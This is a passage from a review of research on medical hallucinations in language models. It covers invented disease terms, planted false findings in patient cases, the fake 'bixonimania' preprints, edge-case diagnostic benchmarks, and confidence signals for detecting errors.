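| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

So a model can often identify a term as doubtful, but doesn't act on this unless the question raises the possibility that the term is made up. Asking what a term means presupposes that it exists, and in ordinary text a definition usually follows such a question. People who need to ask what a term means are also less likely than others to suspect that it is made up.

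Familiar words may add to the problem. In the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising a name suppressed the model's default refusal, and a term like "hemophilia lymphoma" consists entirely of words that a model has seen many times. The full benchmark gives this idea some support. Averaged over the six open models tested on all of it, the hallucination rate on questions about meaning was about 47% for terms built from disease names and about 22% for terms from a collection whose published examples are single coined words, such as "Convulorrhea" and "Airsicol". The collections differ in other ways, so this is suggestive at best. Jung and Gonen also found that models were somewhat more likely to accept invented concepts that closely resembled real ones, though the correlation was only about 0.2.

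Models hallucinated less often on questions that demand a precise answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave a date of origin for 14.1% of the invented terms and a place for 27.1%. Llama 3.1 8B gave a date for under 1% of the terms but defined 26.4% of them. The hallucination rate for invented terms therefore depends heavily on which questions the tester chose.

The scoring also misses some errors and counts some answers that may be true. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that had been scored as abstentions and found that 11 contained a false statement about something else. A model also sometimes answers about a real concept with a similar name without mentioning the switch. The judge counts this as a hallucination even if everything the model wrote about the real concept is correct. Such an answer doesn't invent a fact, but it is still a poor answer because a user could easily miss the substitution.

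### Medical training, size and reasoning

Extra training on medical text helped one model spot invented medical terms but made another worse at it. On about 1,100 such terms, Google's MedGemma 4B had an average hallucination rate of 47.2% across the four kinds of question, compared with 90.1% for the general-purpose Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral 7B, a version of Mistral 7B trained further on biomedical papers, had a rate of 76.0%, compared with 66.8% for the original. All four models are small, and two pairs are too few to show which difference in training was responsible.

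Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate on questions about meaning fell from 22.8% for the smallest model to 8.0% for the 14-billion-parameter model, then rose to 13.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 50.9% of terms, almost twice as many as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model has learned more real terms, but it may also be better at generating a plausible meaning for a false one.

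Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more. DeepSeek-R1 32B defined 67.0% of the invented terms, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B defined 54.8% at its low reasoning setting. When asked directly whether a term existed, both had error rates below 10%. But the study did not compare either model with an otherwise identical non-reasoning model, so something else in their training could be the cause.

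More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS. At the medium setting, its rate on questions about meaning fell to 41.0%. However, about a fifth of its replies hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and the researchers excluded them. On questions about place, only a quarter of the replies finished. If the model reasoned longest about the terms that were hardest for it, the missing replies could have changed the result in either direction.

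A model can also accept few invented concepts because it often declines to answer in general. Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models of similar size rejected the most invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more often on common, real ones. Abstaining on real diseases doesn't help patients who have them, so a test of invented terms needs a matching set of real ones.

### Do invented terms predict behaviour on rare ones?

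Jung and Gonen tested whether invented concepts could stand in for rare ones by comparing abstention rates on invented concepts, rare real ones with at most 15 matches in Dolma, and common ones with at least 500. Across 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question and two sets of concepts, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate on rare concepts and at 0.31 with the rate on common ones.

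Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, mostly by questioning the concept itself or guessing at what it might be. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed and declined only to give the particular detail, for instance because nobody could assign it a date. On a scale where 0 means identical patterns of abstention and 1 means no overlap, the median distance was 0.09 between invented and rare concepts and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

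This is good evidence that models respond to the two groups similarly, but it covers only how often they abstain, not how often they are wrong. A model might answer 40% of questions about both invented and rare diseases. All its descriptions of the invented diseases would be false, but those of the rare diseases could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

The two correlations are also hard to compare. Most of the models seldom abstained on common concepts, so there was little variation from which to measure a correlation. And the 64 combinations come from only eight models, so a few that abstain unusually often or rarely could produce much of the 0.78 correlation.

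Half of the combinations involve topics such as festivals and elections, and the other half mix medical terms with scientific ones. The cut-off for "rare" is also extreme, at fifteen matches in 3.4 billion documents. That would suit a disorder known from a handful of families, but alkaptonuria and most of the diseases in the diagnostic benchmarks almost certainly appear far more often. A model is more likely to recognise the names of these diseases but get the details wrong, and tests that use invented names cannot detect that error.

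### One false finding in a patient's case

In practice, a false detail is more likely to appear among true ones than to be the subject of the question. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York gave six models 300 short patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The models accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases.

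If the notes of a patient with chest pain mention a raised serum neurostatin, a made-up test, a model might hallucinate that the result points to nerve damage and recommend a brain scan. The patient could then undergo a needless scan. A careful doctor would probably ask what the test was, since laboratories do introduce new ones. A model faces the same uncertainty about any test newer than its training data, so the best reply is to say that it doesn't recognise the test and give advice based on the other findings.

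The team then repeated the experiment with an added line warning the model that some of the information might be inaccurate. The average rate at which models went along with the false detail fell from 66% to 44%. This is a reduction of one third, although the senior researcher Eyal Klang describes the warning as "cutting those errors nearly in half" in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*.

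The same group soon tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). Without a warning in the prompt, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. With a warning, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%. This difference resembles the gap in PHANTOMBENCH between questions about existence and questions about meaning. In both cases, a model that could detect the problem failed to do so until the prompt drew attention to it.

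A warning is less useful if it also makes the model question real findings. A model that questioned every unfamiliar test would score perfectly on cases with invented tests but would be a nuisance on a ward that uses new or specialised ones. Assessing a warning therefore requires both the rate at which the model accepts false details and the rate at which the same warning makes it reject true ones.

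In February 2026 the group published a much larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, this time of false claims about real things. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers took real hospital discharge notes and added one false recommendation to each. They also used health myths from Reddit and 300 cases written by doctors, and they varied the wording from neutral to emotional or leading. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this advice.

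Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai reports nine models and more than a million prompts, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also reports 20 models. It adds that errors in discharge notes misled the models more often than errors in social media posts.

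That finding matters for any hospital that uses a model to summarise records, because a mistake in a doctor's note is written in the style that models accepted most often. Accepting the cold milk advice is a different failure from explaining serum neurostatin, because the model could have compared the advice with what it had learned about bleeding but had no knowledge of neurostatin to draw on.

Models can also accept a claim that they have the knowledge to reject. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested this using common drugs with one brand name and one generic name each, and made requests that were illogical if both names referred to the same drug. The models did not reliably resist these requests, even when they had the knowledge to see the flaw. A false-premise test therefore measures both ignorance and compliance, and only ignorance should depend much on how rare the subject is.

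Another study led by Mount Sinai, published in September 2026, tested short safety reminders on 20 models. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% and that 19 of the 20 models improved. The study measured unsafe choices in response to prepared clinical instructions, not acceptance of invented terms, so its results do not update the earlier figures of 66% and 44%.

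### Bixonimania, a disease with its own literature

These inventions were all new to the models, but another invented condition, bixonimania, was not. A team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made it up and in 2024 posted fake papers about it as preprints, which are papers put online before peer review. Chatbots later described bixonimania to users as a real condition. Other researchers then cited the fake work in a journal article, which the journal later retracted.

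Chatbots that explain bixonimania or serum neurostatin give users false information in both cases, but for different reasons. Nobody had written about neurostatin, so the model had to make up its explanation. Preprints described bixonimania, so the model could repeat their claims, either from its training data or from a search. Bang and colleagues define hallucination narrowly, by comparing an answer with the training data, and under their definition a faithful summary of the preprints is not a hallucination.

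The difference affects how the error can be prevented. Teaching a model to abstain when it has no information would stop it from explaining neurostatin, but not from repeating a preprint. Search usually helps with invented terms because it finds nothing, but when a fake paper exists, search could make the error worse by giving that paper to the model. In that case, the model needs some way to judge whether a source is trustworthy.

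This is especially difficult for rare diseases because a real new disorder also enters the literature as one or two reports from a single team. A rule that ignored any disease with so few sources would exclude real ultra-rare diseases along with fake ones. The retracted article made the problem worse for a time by giving bixonimania seemingly independent support. A retraction doesn't necessarily remove the copies that developers have already collected for training.

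One answer can contain both copied and invented errors, as when a chatbot repeats a symptom from the preprints and adds a drug treatment that they never mention. A tester has to compare the answer with the planted text line by line to tell them apart. The case also shows that a list of invented terms stops being a reliable test once it is public, because pages discussing the terms can enter the next model's training data. Jung and Gonen's program can then produce new terms.

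### Which of the errors would change treatment?

Describing a treatment that doesn't exist is more dangerous than getting a reference wrong, but most hallucination rates count both the same. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, separated the two errors in an audit of model answers about orthodontics. They put 100 questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which had access to search. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a bracket system or a measurement.

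Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one that could change a patient's treatment. Nearly all of those 65 described a made-up protocol or concept without expressing doubt, and most of the others gave a wrong number.

The 89.8% consists largely of references that the researchers' software could not confirm. In 78 responses, the only fault was a failed lookup, which left it unclear whether the reference was real. Leaving these out reduces the figure to 74.2%. Many of the remaining references were probably invented, though. The researchers checked all 143 digital identifiers in the responses where the software had confirmed nothing, and none existed.

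References also account for most of the difference between the models:

| Model | Any hallucination | Could change treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% |

Llama gave 10.8 references per response and Claude gave 3.0, so Llama had many more chances to get one wrong. The models are only 6 points apart in the last column, and with 100 questions the study could not reliably distinguish any two of them. This does not show that they are equally safe, because the researchers calculated that the study had only a 56% chance of detecting a 6-point difference.

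The 13.0% depends on how Allaf and Ozcan classified the inventions. They classed an invented device as a waste of the clinician's time, not as a threat to treatment. Including invented devices raises the figure to 24.8%, and the broadest definition they tried raises it to 43.6%. They set the categories themselves, and no outside clinician rated the individual responses. An invented reference can also do indirect harm, because it leaves the reader without a source for checking the advice it supports.

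### From trick questions to ordinary ones

In the orthodontic audit, serious errors appeared in 60 of the 225 responses to questions that contained something invented (26.7%), compared with 5 of the 275 responses to other questions (1.8%). The rate was similar whether the invention was the subject of the question (29.0%) or a detail in an otherwise realistic one (24.8%).

Part of this contrast comes from the scoring rules. The software could record an invented protocol only when the question itself contained an invention. For honest questions, it could detect only suspicious numbers and four specific pieces of outdated advice, so it would have missed any protocol a model made up. The 1.8% rate of dangerous answers to honest questions is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate.

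Even taken at face value, the two rates show how much an overall figure depends on the mix of questions. If *f* is the share of questions that contain something invented, then

$$\text{overall rate} = 26.7\% \times f + 1.8\% \times (1 - f)$$

In the audit, *f* was 45%, which gives the reported overall rate of 13.0%. If only 5% of questions contained an invention, the overall rate would be about 3.1%, and at 1% it would be about 2.1%. The Mount Sinai cases all contained a false detail, so their rates of 50% to 82% measure only how often a model accepts a false detail when there is one. A hospital would also need to know how often its notes contain one.

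*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, classes the 2025 Mount Sinai experiment as not mimicking real-world use because it relied on intentional misrepresentation. This describes the method fairly, since few doctors would deliberately put a non-existent test in a patient's notes. But a model can receive the same kind of false text by accident. A patient may misremember the name of a diagnosis, speech-recognition software may turn a drug's name into a word that doesn't exist, or an AI scribe may record an allergy that nobody mentioned.

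Accidental errors may be easier or harder to catch than the planted ones. A misspelt diagnosis usually resembles a real one, so a model can often guess what the writer meant, and a correct guess helps the patient. But an accidental error can also be a real term in the wrong place, such as the name of a similar-sounding disease, and a model could not detect that from the word alone. This seems particularly likely with rare diseases, because patients and general doctors are less familiar with their names and less likely to notice a mistake. None of these studies measured how often such errors occur in people's real questions to chatbots, so the value of *f* for ordinary medical use is unknown.

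## What goes wrong when a case departs from the usual pattern?

Aspirin is a standard treatment for a suspected heart attack. Doctors avoid giving it to children with a fever because it can trigger Reye syndrome, which damages the brain and liver. But they give it to children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels whose main sign is a fever. All three facts almost certainly appear many times in any large model's training data, but the model can still apply the wrong one, and a child could be harmed as a result.

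Kawasaki disease is an exception to a rule, while other edge cases involve an atypical presentation, such as pneumonia that causes confusion in an old person but no cough or fever. Age alone can also change the answer. A temperature of 38.5°C is seldom an emergency in a healthy six-year-old, but a three-week-old baby with the same temperature needs to go to hospital. Combinations of diseases are difficult because their standard treatments can conflict. Some beta-blockers prescribed for heart failure can provoke an asthma attack, so combining the usual answers for each condition is not enough for a patient who has both.

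Researchers have mostly studied such failures by rewriting exam-style questions, which lets them control the detail that matters. But they seldom break the results down by type of edge case, so these tests don't show whether, for example, very old patients are at more risk than patients on unusual combinations of drugs.

### A cough that came before the drug

Ramipril, a common blood-pressure drug, can cause a dry cough, and the usual remedy is to switch to a different class of drug. In an invented example, a man of 58 tells a chatbot that he takes ramipril and has a dry cough, which began in March, and that he started the drug in May. Ramipril would be the obvious explanation if he hadn't given the dates, but the cough began before he took the drug, so the drug cannot be the original cause. His doctor should look for asthma, acid reflux or something more serious.

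A model could arrive at the same bad advice in several ways. It could ignore the dates and give the standard answer: "Ramipril often causes a dry cough, so ask about switching to losartan." Each part of that reply is acceptable as general advice, and someone checking it for invented facts would find none. The model could instead change the history and write that the cough began after he started the drug, which is an intrinsic hallucination. Or it could acknowledge the dates but explain them away, perhaps by inventing a mechanism in which high blood pressure "primes" the airways for the drug.

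When testers gave chatbots a short patient history in which a cough began before the patient started a drug, the chatbots still attributed the cough to the drug. Avoiding this error required checking that the supposed cause came before the effect, which takes no specialist knowledge.

### Exam questions with a trap

Psychologists call this kind of fixation the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method comes to mind and keeps a person from seeing a better one. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions designed to provoke it. The questions follow the format of the US medical licensing exam. They contain cues for a familiar answer along with a detail that makes that answer wrong, and 53 of them offer the option of seeking more information.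 The researchers kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it, so few failures should be due to a lack of advanced knowledge.

One question describes a lethargic patient who was born without a brain and takes warfarin and aspirin, which both make bleeding more likely. Lethargy in someone on blood thinners normally raises concern about a brain haemorrhage. GPT-4o cited this concern and recommended reversing the warfarin, although a patient without a brain cannot have a brain haemorrhage. The correct choice was to ask for more of the patient's history.

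In another case, a four-year-old boy has broken his legs in a car crash. He was born without a left arm and has lost his right arm below the elbow, and a nurse has recorded a very low blood pressure from what remains of the right arm. OpenAI's o1 chose to recheck the pressure with a cuff on his forehead, and cited specialised paediatric cuffs for this purpose, which do not exist. Rechecking a doubtful reading is usually sensible, but here the model invented a device to make it possible.

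The official answer to that question, to start maintenance fluids, is debatable. A blood-pressure cuff goes around the upper arm, which the boy still has, so the low reading may well be accurate. A child with such low pressure after a crash would usually need fluid much faster than the maintenance rate. Five physicians who took the whole test averaged 66%, and some of their apparent errors may come from questions like this one. The best models of December 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored 50% and 48%, and several others scored near or below the 20% expected from guessing.

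Newer models have closed that gap. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 75%. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians. However, the study included only five physicians, and their average had a 95% confidence interval of 55 to 75%, so a modest difference would have been hard to detect.

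Shidara and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians had got wrong. Over 15 runs, Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 11 of these and reliably wrong on five. The physicians scored 36% on them, but the comparison favors the model because the questions were selected for being ones most physicians missed. The questions have also been public since early 2025, so later models may have trained on them. Members of the same group have since built a benchmark that can generate new questions, described in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026).

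### One changed finding, two diagnoses

Few real patients lack a brain. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, used subtler changes and got much worse results from models of the same generation. They made 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair fits one diagnosis. In the second, a language model has replaced the findings that separate this diagnosis from its closest rival, so that the rival becomes correct while the rest of the story stays the same. The main measure is

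$$\text{trap rate} = \frac{\text{pairs where the model gives the first diagnosis to both cases}}{\text{pairs where it diagnoses the first case correctly}}$$

| Model | First case right | Both cases right | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 40.9% | 11.7% | 53.9% |
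| Qwen3 32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |

Out of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed the original case in about 54. In the altered versions of those 54 cases, it kept the old diagnosis in 28, switched to the correct one in 16, and named a third disease in the other 10.

Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-5's errors by reading its reasoning. In over 35% it never mentioned the decisive finding, like the chatbot that ignores the dates of the cough. In 43% it noted the finding but analysed it too little, and in 22% it argued the finding away to protect its first idea. (The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the cases where GPT-5 did mention the finding, but all three add up to about 100, so they are probably shares of all its errors.)

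Scores on the first cases are low partly because the researchers selected cases for which their source data gave the true diagnosis and its rival almost equal probability. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid, but the results include no doctors' scores, so it is unclear how well a person would do.

The researchers accepted a pair only if at least two of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. Yet when the same three models had to make the diagnosis themselves, their trap rates were between 46% and 61%. Models showed a similar gap with the invented terms in PHANTOMBENCH.

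Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to the effect because they have learned the usual associations too well. That fits the research on overshadowing, but their own figures only partly support it. GPT-5 had a higher trap rate than several weaker models and also got both cases right more often than any other model tested without the team's added reasoning system. The diseases were all common, so the results do not show what happens when the rival diagnosis is rare. A model that knows little about the rival is presumably even more likely to give the familiar diagnosis instead.

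### Taking the right answer off the list

A simpler alteration changes the answer options but not the patient's case. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". In their printed example, this replaced "Reassurance". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the test used the 68 in which the new option was correct. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions.

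All six models scored lower on the altered questions. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell the least. Llama 3.3 70B fell the most and got under half of the altered questions right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o fell by between 26 and 37 percentage points, though the paper's text and table don't match on which model fell by how much.

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, made the same change to about 3,150 questions from MedQA and two other collections. Newer models still lost a quarter to a third of the marks available:

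| Model | Study | Original questions | "None" correct | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Bedi and colleagues | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | Bedi and colleagues | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Bedi and colleagues | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Cocchieri and colleagues | 87.1% | 63.5% | 23.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | Cocchieri and colleagues | 90.6% | 64.1% | 26.5 |
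| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cocchieri and colleagues | 88.9% | 55.2% | 33.7 |

The newer models are not the strongest of their generation, and the researchers ran them at low or medium reasoning settings to save money. More reasoning might reduce the drop, so these figures do not show how the best models of late 2026 would do.

Bedi and colleagues go too far in arguing that, because the medicine hasn't changed, a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions. On the original question it is enough to recognise one good option, but to choose "none" a test-taker has to rule out every other option, and in medicine those are often second best rather than wrong. No doctors sat the altered test, and they might have lost marks too.

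Cocchieri and colleagues provide better evidence that knowledge was not the main obstacle. When they asked the questions without answer options, the three newer models got 83 to 86% right, as judged by other language models. GPT-5 mini scored 85.8% this way and 64.1% when "none" was the correct option. So on at least a fifth of the questions, it could produce the right answer unaided but picked a wrong one from a list that lacked it. A list without the right answer works much like a false premise. A patient can accidentally create the same problem by asking whether a rash is eczema, psoriasis or ringworm when it is something else.

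In a further test, the researchers hid the question and showed only the original options. The three models typically still chose the correct answer 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Clues in the options evidently raise ordinary exam scores, so those scores are a poor guide to how a model will handle a patient when it has no list of answers to choose from.

### How far should a new finding move the diagnosis?

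Doctors usually learn about a case bit by bit and revise their opinion as they go. Medical schools assess this with script concordance tests. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) provides guidelines for them. As *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explains, an item gives a short case and a hypothesis, adds one piece of information, and asks how this affects the hypothesis. The answer is a rating, commonly from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

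There is no single right answer, so the score depends on a panel of experts. In the usual method, a rating earns

$$\text{credit} = \frac{\text{experts who chose that rating}}{\text{experts who chose the most popular rating}}$$

Suppose the hypothesis is that ramipril is causing a man's cough, and the new information is that the cough began before he started the drug. If seven out of ten experts choose −2 and three choose −1, an answer of −2 scores 1 point, −1 scores 3/7 (0.43), and any other answer scores 0. A model that rates the hypothesis as more likely because coughs are common with ramipril would score 0.

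PCMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that McCoy and colleagues gave models 750 such questions from ten international datasets. The models often did worse than senior residents, who are doctors near the end of their specialist training. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the researchers blamed overconfidence. An overconfident model would lose marks under this scoring even when its rating is in the right direction, because −2 earns little where most experts would say −1.

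Reasoning models had no clear advantage here. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the preprint of the study, found that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, although it usually beats GPT-4o on other medical tests. This may be because step-by-step reasoning helps most when the facts force a conclusion, as they do for the patient with no brain, and less when the right response is to become slightly less sure. No one appears to have published script concordance results for models released in 2026.

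Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, got similar results with newer models in a larger study from April 2026. They gave 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 29 standard cases in stages. Every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information, Mass General Brigham reports. But at the earlier stage, the models failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time, according to Medical Economics.

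This seems to conflict with a study in *Science* in which o1 outperformed physicians. According to epocrates' summary, o1 listed the correct diagnosis for 78.3% of 143 difficult published cases and ranked it first in 52%. The two results may measure different things. A strict marker would fail a list that contains the right disease but omits a dangerous alternative that a doctor ought to rule out. Published cases also come with the relevant findings already gathered, which removes much of the difficulty of the early stage.

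### Poor reasoning or missing knowledge?

Kim, Jeong and colleagues, who define hallucination broadly, argue that reasoning is the main problem. They tested seven general-purpose and four medical models on seven tasks from a benchmark called Med-HALT. In three of the tasks, the model has to judge whether a suggested answer is right, notice that none of the options is correct, or deal with a nonsensical question. In the other four, the model gets a PubMed article's title, abstract, number or web address and has to supply another of these details.

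The general models gave hallucination-free responses a median of 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the medical models. By the paper's test statistic, the general model did better in 27 of the 28 pairings of a general and a medical model. Telling models to think step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of hallucination-free responses rose from 87.6% to over 97%. MedGemma's scores ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

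Physicians then audited the remaining errors and attributed 64 to 72% of them to faulty causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. An example would be blaming ramipril for a cough that began before the patient took it. For the study's clinical annotation, seven medically trained annotators used 20 published case records from Massachusetts General Hospital and marked false statements, such as a mention of an irregular pulse that was not in the record.

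Kim, Jeong and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians around the world. Of those who answered, 91.8% said they had encountered a medical hallucination, and 84.7% thought hallucinations could harm patients. Some clinicians presumably skipped these questions, since neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70. The survey shows that clinicians recognise the problem, but it doesn't measure how often models' answers contain hallucinations, and people who have seen such errors may have been more likely to respond.

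The comparison of general and medical models is weaker evidence than it appears, because the medical ones were often built on older models. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 44.6% to 57.3% for three medical models based on Mistral 7B and the first two generations of Llama. The newer, general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 20.8% on largely the same questions. The age of the base model could account for much of that difference. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) notes that the gap Kim, Jeong and colleagues found was much smaller, and not statistically significant, on exam questions.

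Cocchieri and colleagues made a fairer comparison by pairing medical models with the general models they came from. They measured how often a model answered all seven versions of a question correctly. Medical training raised this figure from 8.9% to 12.9% for Llama 3 8B but lowered it from 14.8% to 11.6% for Phi-3.5 mini and from 6.3% to 3.3% for Gemma 3 4B. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*. Medical models did best on diagnosis, while general models did best on decision support and dialogue. Medical training does not reliably protect a model from these errors, but these results don't show that it causes them.

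The claim about reasoning also depends on what the tasks sampled. None of the seven tasks selects questions by how rare a disease is or how much has been written about it. The PubMed tasks require arbitrary facts, and a record number is no easier to work out than an HPO code, but these tasks don't test whether a model knows the signs of an obscure disorder. A score above 97% would be very surprising if it included reciting record numbers from memory, so it probably comes mostly from the other tasks.

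The physicians' audit has a similar limit. A detailed case record already contains much of what the model needs, so its mistakes will tend to look like failures to use information. As in Yang and colleagues' study, the physicians also had only the written answers. If a model recommends against aspirin for a child with Kawasaki disease, they can't tell whether it failed to apply the exception or had barely learned it. The improvement from step-by-step prompting is ambiguous for the same reason, since writing out the steps may help a model recall a fact as well as use it.

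So the evidence that accuracy rises with the amount of relevant text still stands, and these results mostly concern different questions. When a well-documented disease takes an unusual form, the larger problem seems to be that models use the available evidence poorly. Better reasoning should help with that, and the improvement on mARC-QA suggests that it has, but reasoning cannot replace a missing fact. Many real cases will involve both poor use of evidence and missing facts, because an exception to a rule is often a fact that few documents mention.

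### What "rare" means as a number

Unusual reactions to common drugs raise a further difficulty, because patients often learn about them through words such as "rare". For drug labels, the European Commission recommends fixed meanings for these words. In a study in *JAMA Network Open*, Nicholas Jackson, Jessica Ancker and Katerina Andreadis asked four models patients' questions about risk and recorded any numbers the models attached to the words. Vanderbilt Health reports the averages:

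| Word | Recommended meaning | Models' average meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Up to 0.1% | Up to 4% |
| Uncommon | Up to 1% | Up to 12% |
| Common | Up to 10% | Up to 36% |

Among 10,000 people taking a drug, a rare side effect should affect at most ten. The models' average estimate implies that it could affect 400, which is 40 times as many. The exaggeration is greatest for this rarest category and falls to less than four times for "common" side effects. A patient who believed the larger figure might stop taking a drug they need.

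The four models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, varied a great deal and have all since been replaced. They often gave no number, particularly when the question sounded anxious or the condition was serious, although earlier work by Ancker's team found that patients prefer numbers. The models misjudge terms like "rare" much as ordinary people do. The word has no fixed meaning in everyday speech, so 4% is not always wrong. But if a leaflet uses "rare" in its official sense, a model that tells the patient it means up to 4% misstates a risk the leaflet described correctly.

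## Can a model's own uncertainty reveal the error?

When a chatbot wrongly names FAH instead of HGD as the gene for alkaptonuria, the sentence reads the same whether the model gave FAH a much higher probability than HGD or only a slightly higher one. The difference may still show up in the probabilities the model assigned to its words, in its reply when asked how sure it is, or in its answers when the question is repeated. Researchers have tried to use each of these to warn of errors. These methods need no reference source, which helps with diseases that few sources describe, but they measure only the model's uncertainty and don't check its claims against outside evidence.

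| Signal | What it measures | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model considered the words it chose | Token probabilities, which some companies withhold | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | The number the model gives when asked how sure it is | An ordinary chat window | A few words, or a second question |
| Agreement | The share of repeated answers that match | An ordinary chat window | Often ten or more answers |
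| Semantic entropy | How widely the meanings of repeated answers spread | Answers alone, in its simpler version | Often ten answers, plus comparisons between them |
| Activation probe | A pattern in the numbers inside the model | The model's weights | Very little per question, but training needs answers already marked right or wrong |

### Two ways to score a warning

The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidences of 95, 90 and 70, and two wrong answers with confidences of 80 and 60. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

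AUROC looks only at the order of the scores. A model that said 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would score a perfect 1, although its calibration would be terrible. Researchers measure calibration separately, often by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort *n* answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

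where *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *m*. This measure has the opposite blind spot. A model that gets 90% of questions right and always says "90%" has an ECE of zero, but its confidence gives no clue to which answers are wrong.

### Token probability and stated confidence

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared the two cheapest signals on 2,522 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Nine models each chose a lettered option and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model had given to the letter it chose. They had to leave out Claude and Gemini, which did not supply token probabilities at the time. Five of the nine models scored as follows:

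| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
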